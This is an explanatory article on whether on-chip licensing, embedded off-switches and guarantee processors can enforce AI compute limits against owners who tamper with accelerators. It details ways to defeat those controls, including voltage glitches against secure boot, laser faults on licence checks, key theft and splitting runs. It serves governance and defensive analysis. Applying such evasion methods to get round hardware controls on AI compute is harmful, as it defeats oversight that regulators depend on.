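# Can On-Chip Hardware Enforce AI Compute Limits Against Physical Tampering?

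## What is physical tampering, and why would anyone tamper with an AI accelerator?

An AI accelerator is a chip that runs the arithmetic of AI models. The best-known kind is the graphics processor (GPU) used in data centres. Some proposals for governing AI would build a compute limit into these chips, which is a rule that the chip itself enforces on how much, how fast or for how long it may compute. In one version, the chip works only while it holds a valid licence, a cryptographically signed message that permits a set amount of use. Physical tampering means interfering with the chip's power supply, package or silicon. The chip's owner has the best opportunity to do this, and may want to because the limit restrains what they can do with the chip.

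### Why regulators look at compute

Computing power is the easiest input to AI to see and count. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, names three properties that set it apart from data and algorithms. It is detectable, because large training runs need buildings full of equipment and a lot of electricity; excludable, because a seller or government can refuse someone the chips; and quantifiable, because one can count arithmetic operations. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, add that a few companies dominate the supply chain, and that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. A rule aimed at these chips would therefore leave nearly all others unaffected.

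The law already uses compute thresholds to regulate AI. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and attaches extra duties to it. The United States also set a reporting threshold in an executive order, which it revoked in January 2025. But Ansari points out that the European, American and British approaches have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check that the figures are right or that developers have disclosed every relevant training run.

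A limit inside the chip would count computation where it happens. A developer can evade a reporting threshold by misstating a number, but would have to defeat the hardware itself to evade an on-chip limit.

### When the owner is the attacker

Hardware security normally protects the owner's interests. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok et al., 2025) reviews attacks on accelerators that run trained models. These attacks threaten users' private data, the developer's model, the correctness of its answers and the availability of the service. In that setting, the owner helps the security engineer by locking the server room and wants to know about every alarm.

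Many designs exclude physical attacks from their threat model (the list of attackers a design is meant to withstand). One is CHERI, a processor architecture that checks every memory reference in hardware to stop software exploits. In *CHERI under Fault Injection*, Schreyer (2026) used an emulator to show that one or two precisely placed hardware errors were enough for each of four kinds of attack that CHERI otherwise blocks. The emulator let her place each error exactly, so those counts are a minimum and don't estimate the work needed on a real chip. Still, excluding physical attacks is often sensible. Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor explain in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a survey of attacks on circuit boards, that many security architects judge tampering with a chip's interior to cost more than the attacker would gain.

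A compute limit changes that judgement. O'Gara and colleagues describe a different kind of threat model, in which the users may be the attackers and could gain large economic or military advantages by evading the rules unnoticed. The owner supplies the chip's power and cooling, decides who enters the room, has months to work, and can buy spare chips to practise on. An alarm that alerts only the owner is useless if the owner is the attacker. Scale also matters. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading thousands of small licence-checking circuits across each accelerator, with the goal of preventing unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. By that standard, one unlocked chip in a laboratory is tolerable, but a method that anyone can cheaply repeat on another 9,999 is not.

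Game consoles are a useful precedent because their makers have long had to enforce a ban on pirated games against the people who bought the machines. In a talk titled *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (2019), the Microsoft engineer Tony Chen said that people had modified every earlier console to play pirated games, while the Xbox One and PlayStation 4 had gone almost six years without this happening. According to Harrison and colleagues, Microsoft did not worry about tampering inside the Xbox One's chips, which would cost an attacker more than the price of several games, but treated every exposed pin on the circuit board as a way in. Pure Xbox (2026) reported that the console's defences held for more than 12 years, until the researcher Markus Gaasedelen broke them by briefly disturbing the supply voltage. TechSpot calls this the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware-level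 defences.

Lasting twelve years would be a very good result for a compute limit. But the economics behind that result don't carry over, because unlocking a stock of AI accelerators is worth far more than unlocking a few games. The eventual breach came through the power supply and didn't require altering the silicon.

### Why a late signal gives a wrong answer

Disturbing a chip's power supply can defeat a security check, and understanding how takes a little electronics. A transistor is a switch in which the voltage on one terminal controls whether current can flow between the other two. A few transistors together make a logic gate, which takes in bits (a high voltage for 1, a low one for 0) and puts out another bit. An AND gate puts out 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. Long chains of gates can add and multiply numbers, or check whether the signature on a licence is genuine.

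A logic gate by itself does not store data, so a chip also uses flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit. A clock, a signal that alternates between low and high at a steady rate, keeps the flip-flops in step. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Sequential Logic* (2017), a flip-flop samples its input each time the clock rises and holds that value until the next rise. The time from one rise to the next is a clock cycle, which lasts one nanosecond (a billionth of a second) at one gigahertz.

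During each cycle, bits leave one row of flip-flops, pass through the gates and have to arrive at the next row in time. They must in fact arrive slightly early, because a flip-flop's input has to be steady for a short "setup time" before the clock rises. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, an introductory survey of fault injection, give the condition as

$$T_{clk} > D_{clk2q} + D_{pMax} + T_{setup} - T_{skew}$$

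where $T_{clk}$ is the length of the clock cycle, $D_{clk2q}$ the time the first flip-flop takes to put out its bit, $D_{pMax}$ the delay through the slowest chain of gates, $T_{setup}$ the setup time, and $T_{skew}$ the difference between the moments at which the clock signal reaches the two flip-flops. If the right-hand side grows too large, the signal is late. The flip-flop may then store the previous value or a half-finished one, or hover between 0 and 1 before it falls one way or the other. Nothing marks the stored bit as wrong, and the rest of the chip carries on with it.

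The supply voltage comes in through $D_{pMax}$. A network of wires called the power grid carries that voltage to every gate on the chip, and gates slow down when it falls. Liu and colleagues reproduce a textbook formula for the delay of an inverter, the simplest gate:

$$D \propto \frac{1}{V_{DD}-V_{th}}\left[\frac{2V_{th}}{V_{DD}-V_{th}}+\ln\left(3-\frac{4V_{th}}{V_{DD}}\right)\right]$$

Here $V_{DD}$ is the supply voltage and $V_{th}$ is the size of the threshold voltage at which the transistor switches on. With an illustrative threshold of 0.3 volts, if the supply falls from 0.9 to 0.8 volts, a drop of 11%, the delay grows by about 28%. If the clock cycle is 1 nanosecond with no skew, the gates take 0.75 nanoseconds, and the flip-flop's own delay and setup time take a total of 0.15, the signal arrives with 0.1 nanoseconds to spare at the normal voltage. After the drop, the gates take 0.96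 nanoseconds and the total rises to 1.11, so the signal arrives too late and the flip-flop stores whatever is on the wire. The chip's own activity also lowers the voltage, so designers leave slack for ordinary dips, and an attacker has to exceed that slack at the right moment.

### The classes of physical attack

In fault injection, an attacker deliberately disturbs a running chip so that it makes a useful mistake. The fault may be transient, such as a processor skipping a single instruction, or it may persist, such as a stored bit that changes and stays wrong until something overwrites it. In Schreyer's model, neither kind does the chip lasting damage. To defeat a compute limit, the attacker needs a fault that makes the check for an expired licence pass when it should fail, or that keeps the check from running.

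Engineers classify physical attacks on a chip by how far the attacker goes into it. They once usually used two classes, non-invasive and invasive. *Semi-Invasive Attacks*, a short definition Skorobogatov wrote in 2001, added a third class between them.

A non-invasive attack leaves the chip's package closed. The standard example is a glitch, a brief disturbance of the supply voltage or the clock. A dip in voltage lengthens the delay through the gates, while an early clock edge shortens the time allowed for it. Either can make the delay exceed the time allowed, and Liu and colleagues cite experiments in which the two produced identical faults. An electromagnetic pulse from a coil held near the chip is also non-invasive, and it affects a smaller area than a voltage glitch, which reaches the whole chip at once. Liu and colleagues put the equipment at roughly $50 to $600 for glitches and $4,000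 to more than $10,000 for electromagnetic pulses. Voltage glitches are imprecise but easy to copy. Skorobogatov counted this among the main dangers of non-invasive attacks, which often scale well because others can reproduce the equipment at low cost.

In a semi-invasive attack, the attacker opens the package to expose the chip but leaves intact the passivation, the thin protective layer over its circuits, and makes no electrical contact with the wires inside. The most important example for what follows is laser fault injection, in which a focused pulse of light disturbs one small region of the chip without affecting the rest. In some experiments, it was precise enough to flip a single bit. Liu and colleagues list equipment from $500 to more than $50,000 and quote a success rate near 100% for lasers, against 1.4% for glitches and about 2% for electromagnetic pulses. Those figures come from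 separate experiments, so they are better evidence of the precision of lasers in general than of the odds against any particular chip.

An invasive attack goes through the chip's protective layer to reach the circuits. The attacker may place a fine probe on an internal wire to read its signals, or edit the circuit with a focused ion beam, which cuts and deposits material on a microscopic scale. Petrie considers an edit that bypasses a licence check or fixes it permanently in the "valid" state, but says the most advanced chips have features too small for common ion-beam tools to resolve. Skorobogatov says invasive attacks take hours or weeks in a specialised laboratory, but O'Gara and colleagues warn that the instruments are getting cheaper.

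### Resistance, response and evidence

People often use "tamper-proof" for several different properties of protected chips. O'Gara and colleagues use the term only for hardware that no relevant attacker has the capabilities and budget to defeat. Tamper resistance is a weaker property that makes an attack too expensive for some attackers, but not all.

Tamper response is what a device does when it detects an attack. It might reset itself, erase its keys or shut down permanently. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) also includes self-destruction. All of these responses require a sensor that detects the attack while it is happening and circuitry that can still respond.

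Tamper evidence consists of traces that an inspector can find after an attack, such as a broken seal or a package that someone has opened and closed again. It doesn't prevent the attack, and it works only if the inspector is independent of the owner and the attack leaves a mark. According to Skorobogatov's *Tamper resistance and physical attacks* (2006), non-invasive attacks normally leave none. A voltage glitch, for example, can be over in an instant and leave the chip looking the same, so a circuit on the chip would have to detect it as it happens. Reuel and colleagues caution more generally that there is only limited evidence that tamper-proofing succeeds in practice.

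### Missed alarms and false alarms

A sensor can miss a successful attack (a missed alarm) or report an attack that did not happen (a false alarm). Most sensors compare a measurement with a threshold, and a more sensitive setting catches fainter attacks but also raises more false alarms from harmless disturbances. Harrison and colleagues argue that this makes tamper detection a statistical problem. They would like researchers to state how likely a defence is to detect a given attack, rather than list the test cases it caught, as most do now.

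Even small rates of either failure are serious for a compute limit. Suppose a sensor catches 99 of every 100 successful faults, and the chip resets each time it does. The owner can keep trying, and by the hundredth successful fault there is a 63% chance that at least one has gone undetected. If the chip instead disabled itself permanently at the first alarm, the attacker would lose a chip on most attempts.

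That harsher response makes false alarms much more damaging. O'Gara and colleagues note that even a low rate of false alerts per chip could cause serious problems in a cluster of thousands, and leading developers train on clusters of more than 100,000 accelerators. If each chip in a cluster of that size raised one false alarm a year, the operator would face about 274 a day, or one every five minutes. A reset each time would repeatedly interrupt training. Permanent shutdown would destroy the whole cluster within a year, even if no one attacked it.

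## How would a compute limit be built into an AI accelerator?

A chip that enforces a licence needs a meter to count its work and a throttle to slow or stop that work when the licensed amount runs out. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024), written for the American research organisation RAND, proposed such a scheme. It is called offline licensing because the owner can bring licences to the chip by any route and the chip needs no internet connection.

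The meter could count arithmetic operations, data moved to and from memory, traffic between chips, energy or clock cycles, according to a list O'Gara and colleagues take from the RAND paper. Modern GPUs already track many of these. Laws set their thresholds in arithmetic operations, but clock cycles are easier to count and harder to falsify. A meter of clock cycles measures time, so a chip waiting for data uses up its licence as fast as one multiplying matrices.

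The throttle could cut off a single capability, such as memory transfers, or everything at once. Ansari reports that in the RAND scheme, a GPU falls to 1% of its computational performance when its licence expires. Intel already sells a similar system, called On Demand, in which customers buy licences to unlock certain features of a chip. Licensing a chip is therefore fairly ordinary engineering, and the hard part is enforcing the licence against an owner who wants to remove it.

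Engineers could put the meter and throttle in the firmware of existing chips, in thousands of small circuits spread across a new chip, or in a separate processor sealed in with the accelerator. The attacker's target would be different in each design.

### Licences in the firmware

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes the simplest licensing scheme that a manufacturer could add to existing chips by updating their firmware, the low-level code that runs them.

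When the chip starts, a security feature called secure boot checks that the manufacturer signed the firmware. The firmware then looks in memory for an unused licence. It accepts one only if the licence names this chip, has a higher number than any licence the chip has used, grants a sensible amount of compute and carries the regulator's signature. The firmware checks the signature with the regulator's public key. Making a valid signature requires the matching private key, which the regulator keeps. If the licence passes these checks, the firmware records it as used and adds the granted amount to the meter. The meter falls with each clock cycle, and at zero the chip halts and looks for another licence.

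Petrie's sample licence grants 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles. At one gigahertz that lasts a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days.

The chip has to record used licences in memory that its owner cannot rewrite, or the owner could restore an old copy of the record and use the same licence again. Petrie suggests using spare eFuses, tiny fuses that a chip can blow but not repair, though there may be only tens or hundreds of them. If a chip had 100 and blew one for each licence, it could take a new licence only every 18 days on average over a five-year life. Larger licences would make the fuses last longer, but in this design the chip loses any unused part of a licence when its power goes off. It would also lose the unused part if a tamper response cleared the meter, so frequent false alarms would use up fuses as well as the operator's time.

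For chips without such memory, Petrie proposes instead that the chip generate a random request each time it starts, which the regulator signs and returns. An old licence won't work because it matches an earlier request.

The limit depends on the check that the firmware is genuine, since altered firmware could omit the meter. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that in chips without protection against glitches, a voltage glitch can make this check pass when it should fail. If the manufacturer signs a release with an exploitable flaw, any chip that still accepts that version can run it indefinitely. Rollback protection, a stored minimum version number that can only rise, prevents chips that have already moved to a newer version from returning to the flawed one. Petrie infers from Nvidia's published description of its H100, a data-centre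 GPU, that the chip already has secure boot, rollback protection and the secure memory that rollback protection needs.

A firmware scheme could also use the performance counters built into GPUs for debugging. According to Ansari, the H100's counters track floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power and traffic on its links to other devices. The RAND proposal would add logic that limits these counts according to a licence. Ansari considers this the cheapest option and the weakest against an adversary, because the counters are accessible through firmware interfaces and were not designed to resist tampering. Petrie notes that comparing several counters could expose a false reading, but this would help only if a mismatch carried a penalty for the owner, such as losing the rest of the current licence.

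The chip can check a licence without storing a secret, but it needs one to report to the regulator. To show that it has installed the licensing firmware, the chip signs a description of its own state with a private key stored inside it. Someone who extracted that key could forge reports about the chip, but not licences for it.

Moving the check from ordinary firmware into dedicated hardware would strengthen the scheme. The American think tank CNAS (2024) proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip if its firmware was invalid or a required licence was out of date. Such a module is harder to break than ordinary firmware, but an attacker still needs to break only one module.

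### Thousands of security blocks

Petrie's later design, the embedded off-switch, responds to this weakness by repeating the check thousands of times across the chip. Each copy, called a security block, controls one small part of the accelerator and works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, every block has a usage allowance of zero. Each block generates a random number, called a nonce.
2. A controller on the chip collects the nonces and sends them to the authorising body, probably through the chip's owner.
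3. The authoriser signs a licence for each nonce and sends it back. The licence works for that nonce only.
4. The block checks the signature and, if it is genuine, adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation lowers the allowance by one. At zero, the block halts the essential logic under its control until a new licence arrives.

The essential logic does a simple job that the chip needs in order to work. A block might perform additions, or route data to the left if its address begins with 0 and to the right if it begins with 1. An accelerator with many such blocks disabled would produce wrong results. The chip stops by itself when licences stop coming, so nobody has to send an "off" signal, which might never reach a stolen chip in a shielded room.

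The nonce prevents an owner from using a licence twice. It is 128 bits long, which gives about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible values. If a million chips with 10,000 blocks each renewed their licences twice a day for five years, the authoriser would issue about 3.65 × 10<sup>13</sup> licences. The chance that a new nonce matched one in any of those licences would be about 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>, the same figure Petrie gives. The blocks can generate nonces with a ring oscillator, a loop of gates whose output flips back and forth at slightly irregular intervals. One published version needs only about 70 transistors.

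Petrie writes in one place that an attacker would have to defeat every block and in another that they would have to defeat the majority. The number depends on the chip's layout. If some route through the chip avoids the blocks, a programmer could rewrite the workload to use that route and would need no licence. Petrie therefore wants auditors to confirm that several blocks control every path for computation and data. The claim of redundancy depends on this audit, which would be demanding on a chip with 80 billion transistors.

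The limit still holds if any one block fails, but a failure in something the blocks share would affect all of them. The most serious would be the theft of the authoriser's private key. The thief could license every chip that uses the matching public key, and the manufacturer could not replace that public key on chips already sold because it is part of their wiring. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to sign each licence and using different keys for different batches of chips. A flaw that made the random number generator repeat nonces would also be serious, because old licences would work again.

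In the main design the chip stores no secret. An attacker could map every transistor in a block and still be unable to sign a licence. Petrie also describes variants that would protect against a flaw in the main design, and some of these do store secrets:

- One replaces the random number with a block ID and a count of past licences, kept in antifuses, which are one-way memory bits. Daily licences for five years would need about 2,000 bits. This variant needs no secret, but writing to antifuses takes a high voltage, and an attacker may be able to cut off its source.
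- Another uses a 256-bit secret key that the block shares with the authoriser, because future quantum computers may break common public-key methods. Each block should have a different key, so that reading one does not unlock the rest.
- A third does without cryptography. The block and the authoriser share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence has to contain 50 that the nonce selects. A hundred monthly licences would give away up to half of the secret.

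A chip could mix several kinds of block so that no single flaw would open all of them, but some blocks would then contain information an attacker would want to read out.

### Would the blocks fit?

Petrie's estimate of the area starts from a published circuit that can check signatures with fewer than 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate that comes to 36,000, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 for a complete block. For 10,000 blocks on an H100,

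$$10{,}000 \times 40{,}000 = 4\times10^{8}, \qquad \frac{4\times10^{8}}{8\times10^{10}} = 0.5\%$$

so the blocks would take up 400 million of the chip's 80 billion transistors.

The rounding leaves only about 4,000 transistors, or a thousand gates, for everything else in the block. Ansari thinks this budget is tight once designers add glitch detectors and protection against side channels, which are unintended signals, such as variations in power use, that can reveal what a circuit is computing. Ansari bases this objection on smartcards and payment terminals, where such protection takes area, power and design effort that Petrie's estimate leaves out.

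The objection applies only in part to the main design. Side-channel protection keeps a circuit from leaking secrets, so it would matter for blocks with a shared key but not for the main block, which holds no secret. Glitch detectors would matter for both, since a fault could make a block accept a bad licence whether or not it holds a secret. If protection made each block ten times larger, 10,000 blocks would take up 5% of the transistors and 1,000 blocks would take up 0.5%. A manufacturer would have to use a noticeable share of an expensive chip or include fewer blocks for an attacker to defeat.

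Petrie expects that thousands of extra blocks, besides taking up area, could complicate the chip's physical design, and a faulty block could stop a paying customer's work. The licences also create traffic. A nonce takes 16 bytes, so a chip with 10,000 blocks would send out 160 kilobytes per renewal, and a cluster of 100,000 such chips would send out 16 gigabytes. Petrie's figure of about 10 kilobytes per chip is closer to what 1,000 blocks would need. Operators who keep a data centre disconnected from the outside world may object to either amount, because other data could leave by the same route.

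### A guarantee processor in an enclosure

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, put enforcement in one well-protected place. An early *flex HEGs memo* (2024) described firmware that would check a chip's work against rules that several parties set together. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) developed the idea into a design with two main parts. A guarantee processor, a small general-purpose computer, checks what the accelerator does. A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds the guarantee processor, the accelerator and the accelerator's memory.

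In the version that Petrie and Aarne describe in most detail, the guarantee processor controls an "interlock", a component on the only path for data and instructions into the accelerator. The interlock can read this traffic, block it, and encrypt whatever leaves the enclosure. It treats the accelerator as a black box, so its designers would need to know less about how the accelerator works internally and could more easily adapt the interlock to chips from different manufacturers.

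This arrangement could enforce a limit on a whole training run. A licence on a single chip limits how long that chip works, but a large model takes shape on many thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Petrie and Aarne propose that each interlock keep a log of how many operations each accelerator has contributed to the data it holds. The log starts at zero after a restart. Whenever an accelerator sends data to another, its interlock attaches the log, and the receiving interlock merges it with its own:

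$$L(s) \leftarrow \max\bigl(L(s),\,L'(s)\bigr), \qquad F=\sum_s L(s)$$

Here $L(s)$ is the number of operations in the local log for accelerator $s$, $L'(s)$ is the number in the incoming log, and $F$ is the total that could have contributed to the data.

Keeping a separate log entry for each accelerator avoids counting the same work twice. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. With only a running total, A would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, A would list 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. A log for a million accelerators would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators normally send each other.

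A developer could try to get around the count by stopping a run at the limit and feeding its result into a "new" run as outside data. Petrie and Aarne propose that the chips use such data only after an auditor has vouched for it or a delay has passed. With a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and a delay of three months, they estimate that reaching 10<sup>27</sup> in successive runs would take at least 30 months.

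This design requires each interlock to measure how much work its own accelerator has done, and the log is only as reliable as those measurements. Petrie and Aarne suggest basing them on performance counters, the code that the accelerator runs, or its power use. An enclosure would keep the owner's tools away from the counters, but it would not stop the accelerator's own firmware from falsifying the count.

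Once the guarantee processor has a count, it can stop the accelerator at the limit. It can also require a current licence, or block a chip that has gone too long without a firmware update. Petrie and colleagues give three months as an example.

The interlock's position determines how much it can read and how fast it has to be. Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost of encrypting the traffic on an H100 by assuming about 75 operations per byte and comparing the total with the chip's computing power:

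| Where the interlock sits | Traffic it would handle | Bandwidth | Encryption cost, as a share of the H100's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the chip and its memory | Everything the chip reads from or writes to main memory | about 3,000 GB/s | about 11% |
| On NVLink | Data exchanged with nearby accelerators | 900 GB/s | about 3% |
| On the PCIe connection | Data on the route to the wider network | 128 GB/s | about 0.5% |

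Ansari says it is an open question how much performance a chip would lose if all its traffic passed through a guarantee processor. These figures only partly answer it because they cover encryption but not the checks, and dedicated circuits could do the encryption more efficiently. Petrie and Aarne favour the network interface controller, the component that connects accelerators to the wider network, because companies other than the accelerator's manufacturer could modify or replace it. This option is inexpensive, but the controller can monitor only the traffic that passes through it. Petrie and Aarne also acknowledge that an attacker may find it easier to separate an added component from the accelerator than one built into the same chip.

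If the guarantee processor fails, or someone finds a way to feed the accelerator without it, the limit no longer works. Ansari calls the processor a single point of failure, but says it is easier to harden than thousands of blocks with no common protective boundary. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and letting the majority decide. This would help against a defect or hidden backdoor in one of them, but less against an attacker who had got through the enclosure and could reach all three.

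A FlexHEG's guarantee processor must also store a private key to sign its claims and further keys to encrypt traffic between accelerators. If the enclosure detects an intrusion, it would erase these keys. Erasure stops a compromised device from making believable claims, but the accelerator can still multiply matrices without a signing key. Enforcing a compute limit after tampering would therefore require permanently disabling the accelerator, for example by blowing large numbers of microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues treat this response as optional.

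### Limits on communication between chips

Another kind of limit would cap how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, without restricting its own computing, so that nobody could combine enough chips to train a leading model. In Kulp and colleagues' version, called "Fixed Set," a chip would have fast connections to an approved group of chips and slow ones to all others. Ansari describes a related proposal that would cap connections outside the group at 1 gigabyte per second, compared with 900 on the H100's NVLink.

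Training methods increasingly work over slow connections, which may weaken a bandwidth limit. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, and that one such project synchronised its computers only once every 38 minutes. A ceiling of 1 gigabyte per second is 8 gigabits per second, faster than most internet connections, so methods of this kind could run within it. These models are much smaller than the largest ones, and it is unclear how far the methods will scale. Even so, a bandwidth limit relies on the assumption that training needs fast connections, while a limit on each chip's own work does not.

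### How close are these designs to working hardware?

Ansari's April 2026 survey rates on-chip operation counting, FlexHEG verification and embedded off-switches as needing research and development. On its four-step scale, this means a mechanism is technically plausible but has no working prototype. On-chip bandwidth limits get the lowest rating, "speculative". *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also treats FlexHEGs as a concept, and recommends pursuing offline licensing and Fixed Set in parallel to reduce risk sooner.

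Secure boot and performance counters already exist in commercial chips, and Petrie and Aarne mention a FlexHEG prototype that takes high-resolution measurements of an accelerator's power use. Such a device could help meter compute, but it would still need a throttle and protection against an owner disconnecting it.

Changing the firmware appeared to be the quickest route. In 2024 Petrie estimated three months for a proof of concept, six for a sturdier version and about a year to deployment, but cautioned that the details of the chips were not public. Secure boot means that only the manufacturer can sign the new firmware, so this route requires its help.

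New hardware takes much longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding a FlexHEG to all leading accelerator designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for training the most advanced models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work. Embedded off-switches would take similarly long because they also require a new chip. Adding FlexHEG components to existing accelerators might take only two to four years if integration proved easy.

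Petrie and colleagues are confident that some form of FlexHEG is feasible, but expect compromises on security in early versions. Ansari would choose the design based on the likely opponent, using existing counters for domestic rules where data-centre operators cooperate, and enclosed guarantee processors for agreements between states that do not trust each other.

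## How does a laser pulse cause an error, and what trace does it leave?

All of these designs depend on small circuits checking licences correctly. A laser pulse can make one gate in such a circuit output the wrong bit for less than a nanosecond, which may be long enough for the chip to store it. The pulse also lowers the supply voltage around the gate, and a sensor on the chip may be able to measure this drop even if the light never hits the sensor.

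### From light to a wrong bit

Chips combine two kinds of silicon. N-type silicon has spare electrons that can carry current. P-type silicon has "holes", places where an electron is missing, which behave like positive charges. The boundary between the two is called a junction. When the n-type side is at the higher voltage, the junction is reverse-biased, meaning it blocks current and has a strong electric field across it. A working chip contains many reverse-biased junctions because they keep its transistors electrically separate from the silicon underneath.

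A photon with enough energy knocks an electron loose in silicon and leaves a hole behind. The longest wavelength that can do this is about 1.1 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). According to *Shoot on (Core)Sight* (2026), silicon absorbs light of slightly shorter wavelengths so weakly that the light can pass through the body of the chip and still free charge near the transistors. Attackers can therefore shine a laser through the back of a chip. A metal shield over the front gives no protection against this, according to Farheen, Tajik and Forte in *SPRED*.

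Most of the freed electrons and holes recombine with no effect. Near a reverse-biased junction, however, the field pulls them in opposite directions, creating a pulse of current. *The case of using CMOS FD-SOI rather than CMOS bulk* (Dutertre, Beroulle and colleagues, 2018) describes two stages. In the first few picoseconds (trillionths of a second), the field stretches along the beam and collects the nearby charge, which produces a sharp peak. The remaining charge drifts in more slowly, and the current can continue for a few hundred picoseconds after the light stops, a substantial part of a clock cycle at one gigahertz. The current can reach a few milliamps, and it grows with the area of the junction and the voltage across it.

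In an inverter, one transistor can connect the output to the supply and another can connect it to ground. When the input is 0, the first is on, the second is off, and the output is 1. The drain of the switched-off transistor, the terminal joined to the output, is then at the supply voltage while the silicon around it is at ground, so its junction is reverse-biased. Light striking there creates a current that drains charge from the output. The switched-on transistor replaces this charge, and Farheen and colleagues explain that the output falls to 0 only if the light produces more current than that transistor can supply. When the input is 1, the sensitive spot is the drain of the other transistor, and light there can raise the output from 0 to 1. The chip's vulnerable spots therefore depend on the data it is processing.

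If a laser pulse hits a memory cell, it can flip the stored bit directly. If it hits a logic gate, it temporarily produces a wrong voltage, which causes an error only if it reaches a flip-flop around the moment the clock rises. In a licence check, that flip-flop might hold the bit that records whether the signature was valid.

### The second current

The pulse also produces a larger current that flows straight from the supply to ground, bypassing the gate's output. The transistors that connect outputs to the supply sit in a pocket of n-type silicon called a well. The well is at the supply voltage and the p-type silicon around it is at ground, so the junction between them is reverse-biased whatever data the chip is processing. Light that strikes this junction produces the larger current.

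The well is much bigger than a drain, and the current is proportional to the area of the junction. Ebrahimabadi, Mehjabin and colleagues (2023), in *DELFINES*, therefore relate the two currents by

$$I_{PGN} = N \times I_{gate}, \qquad N=\frac{\text{illuminated well area}}{\text{illuminated drain area}}$$

where $I_{gate}$ is the current that disturbs the gate and $I_{PGN}$ is the current drawn through the power grid. On a 28-nanometre chip, $N$ was between 8 and 20. (The figure in nanometres names a generation of manufacturing, and smaller numbers mean newer, smaller transistors.) If the power grid has resistance $R$, the supply voltage near the spot falls by

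$$\Delta V = R \times I_{PGN}$$

An earlier simulation by the same group, in Ebrahimabadi, Mehjabin and colleagues' *Detecting Laser Fault Injection Attacks via Time-to-Digital Converter Sensors* (2022), used a gate current of 0.15 milliamps and a grid current of 1 milliamp. Through 50 ohms, 1 milliamp lowers a 1-volt supply by 50 millivolts, or 5%. Using the earlier delay formula and illustrative threshold of 0.3 volts, gates in that area would slow by about 10%. The grid current here is only about 6.7 times the gate current, a deliberately hard case for a sensor. If it were 20 times the same gate current, or 3 milliamps, the drop would be 150 millivolts.

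The drop can be far larger. *Role of Laser-Induced IR Drops in the Occurrence of Faults* (Viera, Dutertre and colleagues, 2017) simulated a small 28-nanometre processor with about 5,000 cells (gates and flip-flops) and a 1-volt supply. The supply voltage dropped by at most 50 millivolts in normal operation, but by up to 791 millivolts under a laser spot 5 micrometres wide, which left the worst-affected cells with about a fifth of their normal voltage. The laser also raised the chip's peak current to roughly ten times its usual level.

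The two simulations differ greatly in how conspicuous the laser attack is. In the second, the laser causes a voltage drop about 16 times the largest ordinary one. In the first, it causes a drop of 50 millivolts, the same size as the drop that the processor in the second simulation causes by itself. An attacker who uses no more light than necessary may therefore leave a trace that is hard to distinguish from switching noise.

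### The supply drop helps to cause the error

The larger current is more than a by-product. It can make a signal late, as a voltage glitch does. It also weakens the switched-on transistor that holds the output at its proper value. Viera and colleagues estimate that the drop enlarges the disturbance at the output by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-\dfrac{V_{drop}}{V_{DD}-V_{th}}}$$

With a 1-volt supply and a 0.3-volt threshold, a drop of 0.2 volts makes the disturbance 40% larger.

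To measure the effect of the supply drop, they moved the simulated spot across the processor in 10-micrometre steps, first with the gate current alone and then with both currents. Including the supply drop raised the number of faults 5.4-fold for a 250-picosecond pulse that began 0.3 nanoseconds before the clock edge, and 48-fold for one that began 0.5 nanoseconds before it. The 48-fold increase is relative to a very small number, since the grid had only about 96 positions and the gate current alone must have caused faults at just one or two of them.

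Later estimates are lower. *Standard CAD Tool-Based Method for Simulation of Laser-Induced Faults in Large-Scale Circuits* (Viera, Dutertre and colleagues, 2018) found that leaving out the supply drop undercounted faults by a factor of up to 3.1. *Simulation and Experimental Demonstration of the Importance of IR-Drops During Laser Fault-Injection* (2020), from the same group, added experiments on real circuits and found a factor of at most 2.4. The experiments also supported the claim that a laser pulse always causes some supply drop in circuits with transistors this small.

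The voltage drop is useful to a defender because an attacker can't easily cause the error without it. In *DELFINES*, a grid with lower resistance produced a smaller drop, but the attacker then needed a larger gate current to cause the error.

### Why the trace spreads, and what makes it fainter

A wrong bit travels only along the wires that lead out of its gate, but the voltage drop also reaches neighbouring gates because they share the power grid. In the processor that Viera and colleagues simulated, the drop extended more than 60 micrometres along the supply wires but only about 10 micrometres across them. A sensor on the same wires could therefore detect a pulse that landed many spot widths away, if the pulse landed in the direction the wires run. These distances are within one small block of circuitry, not across a whole chip.

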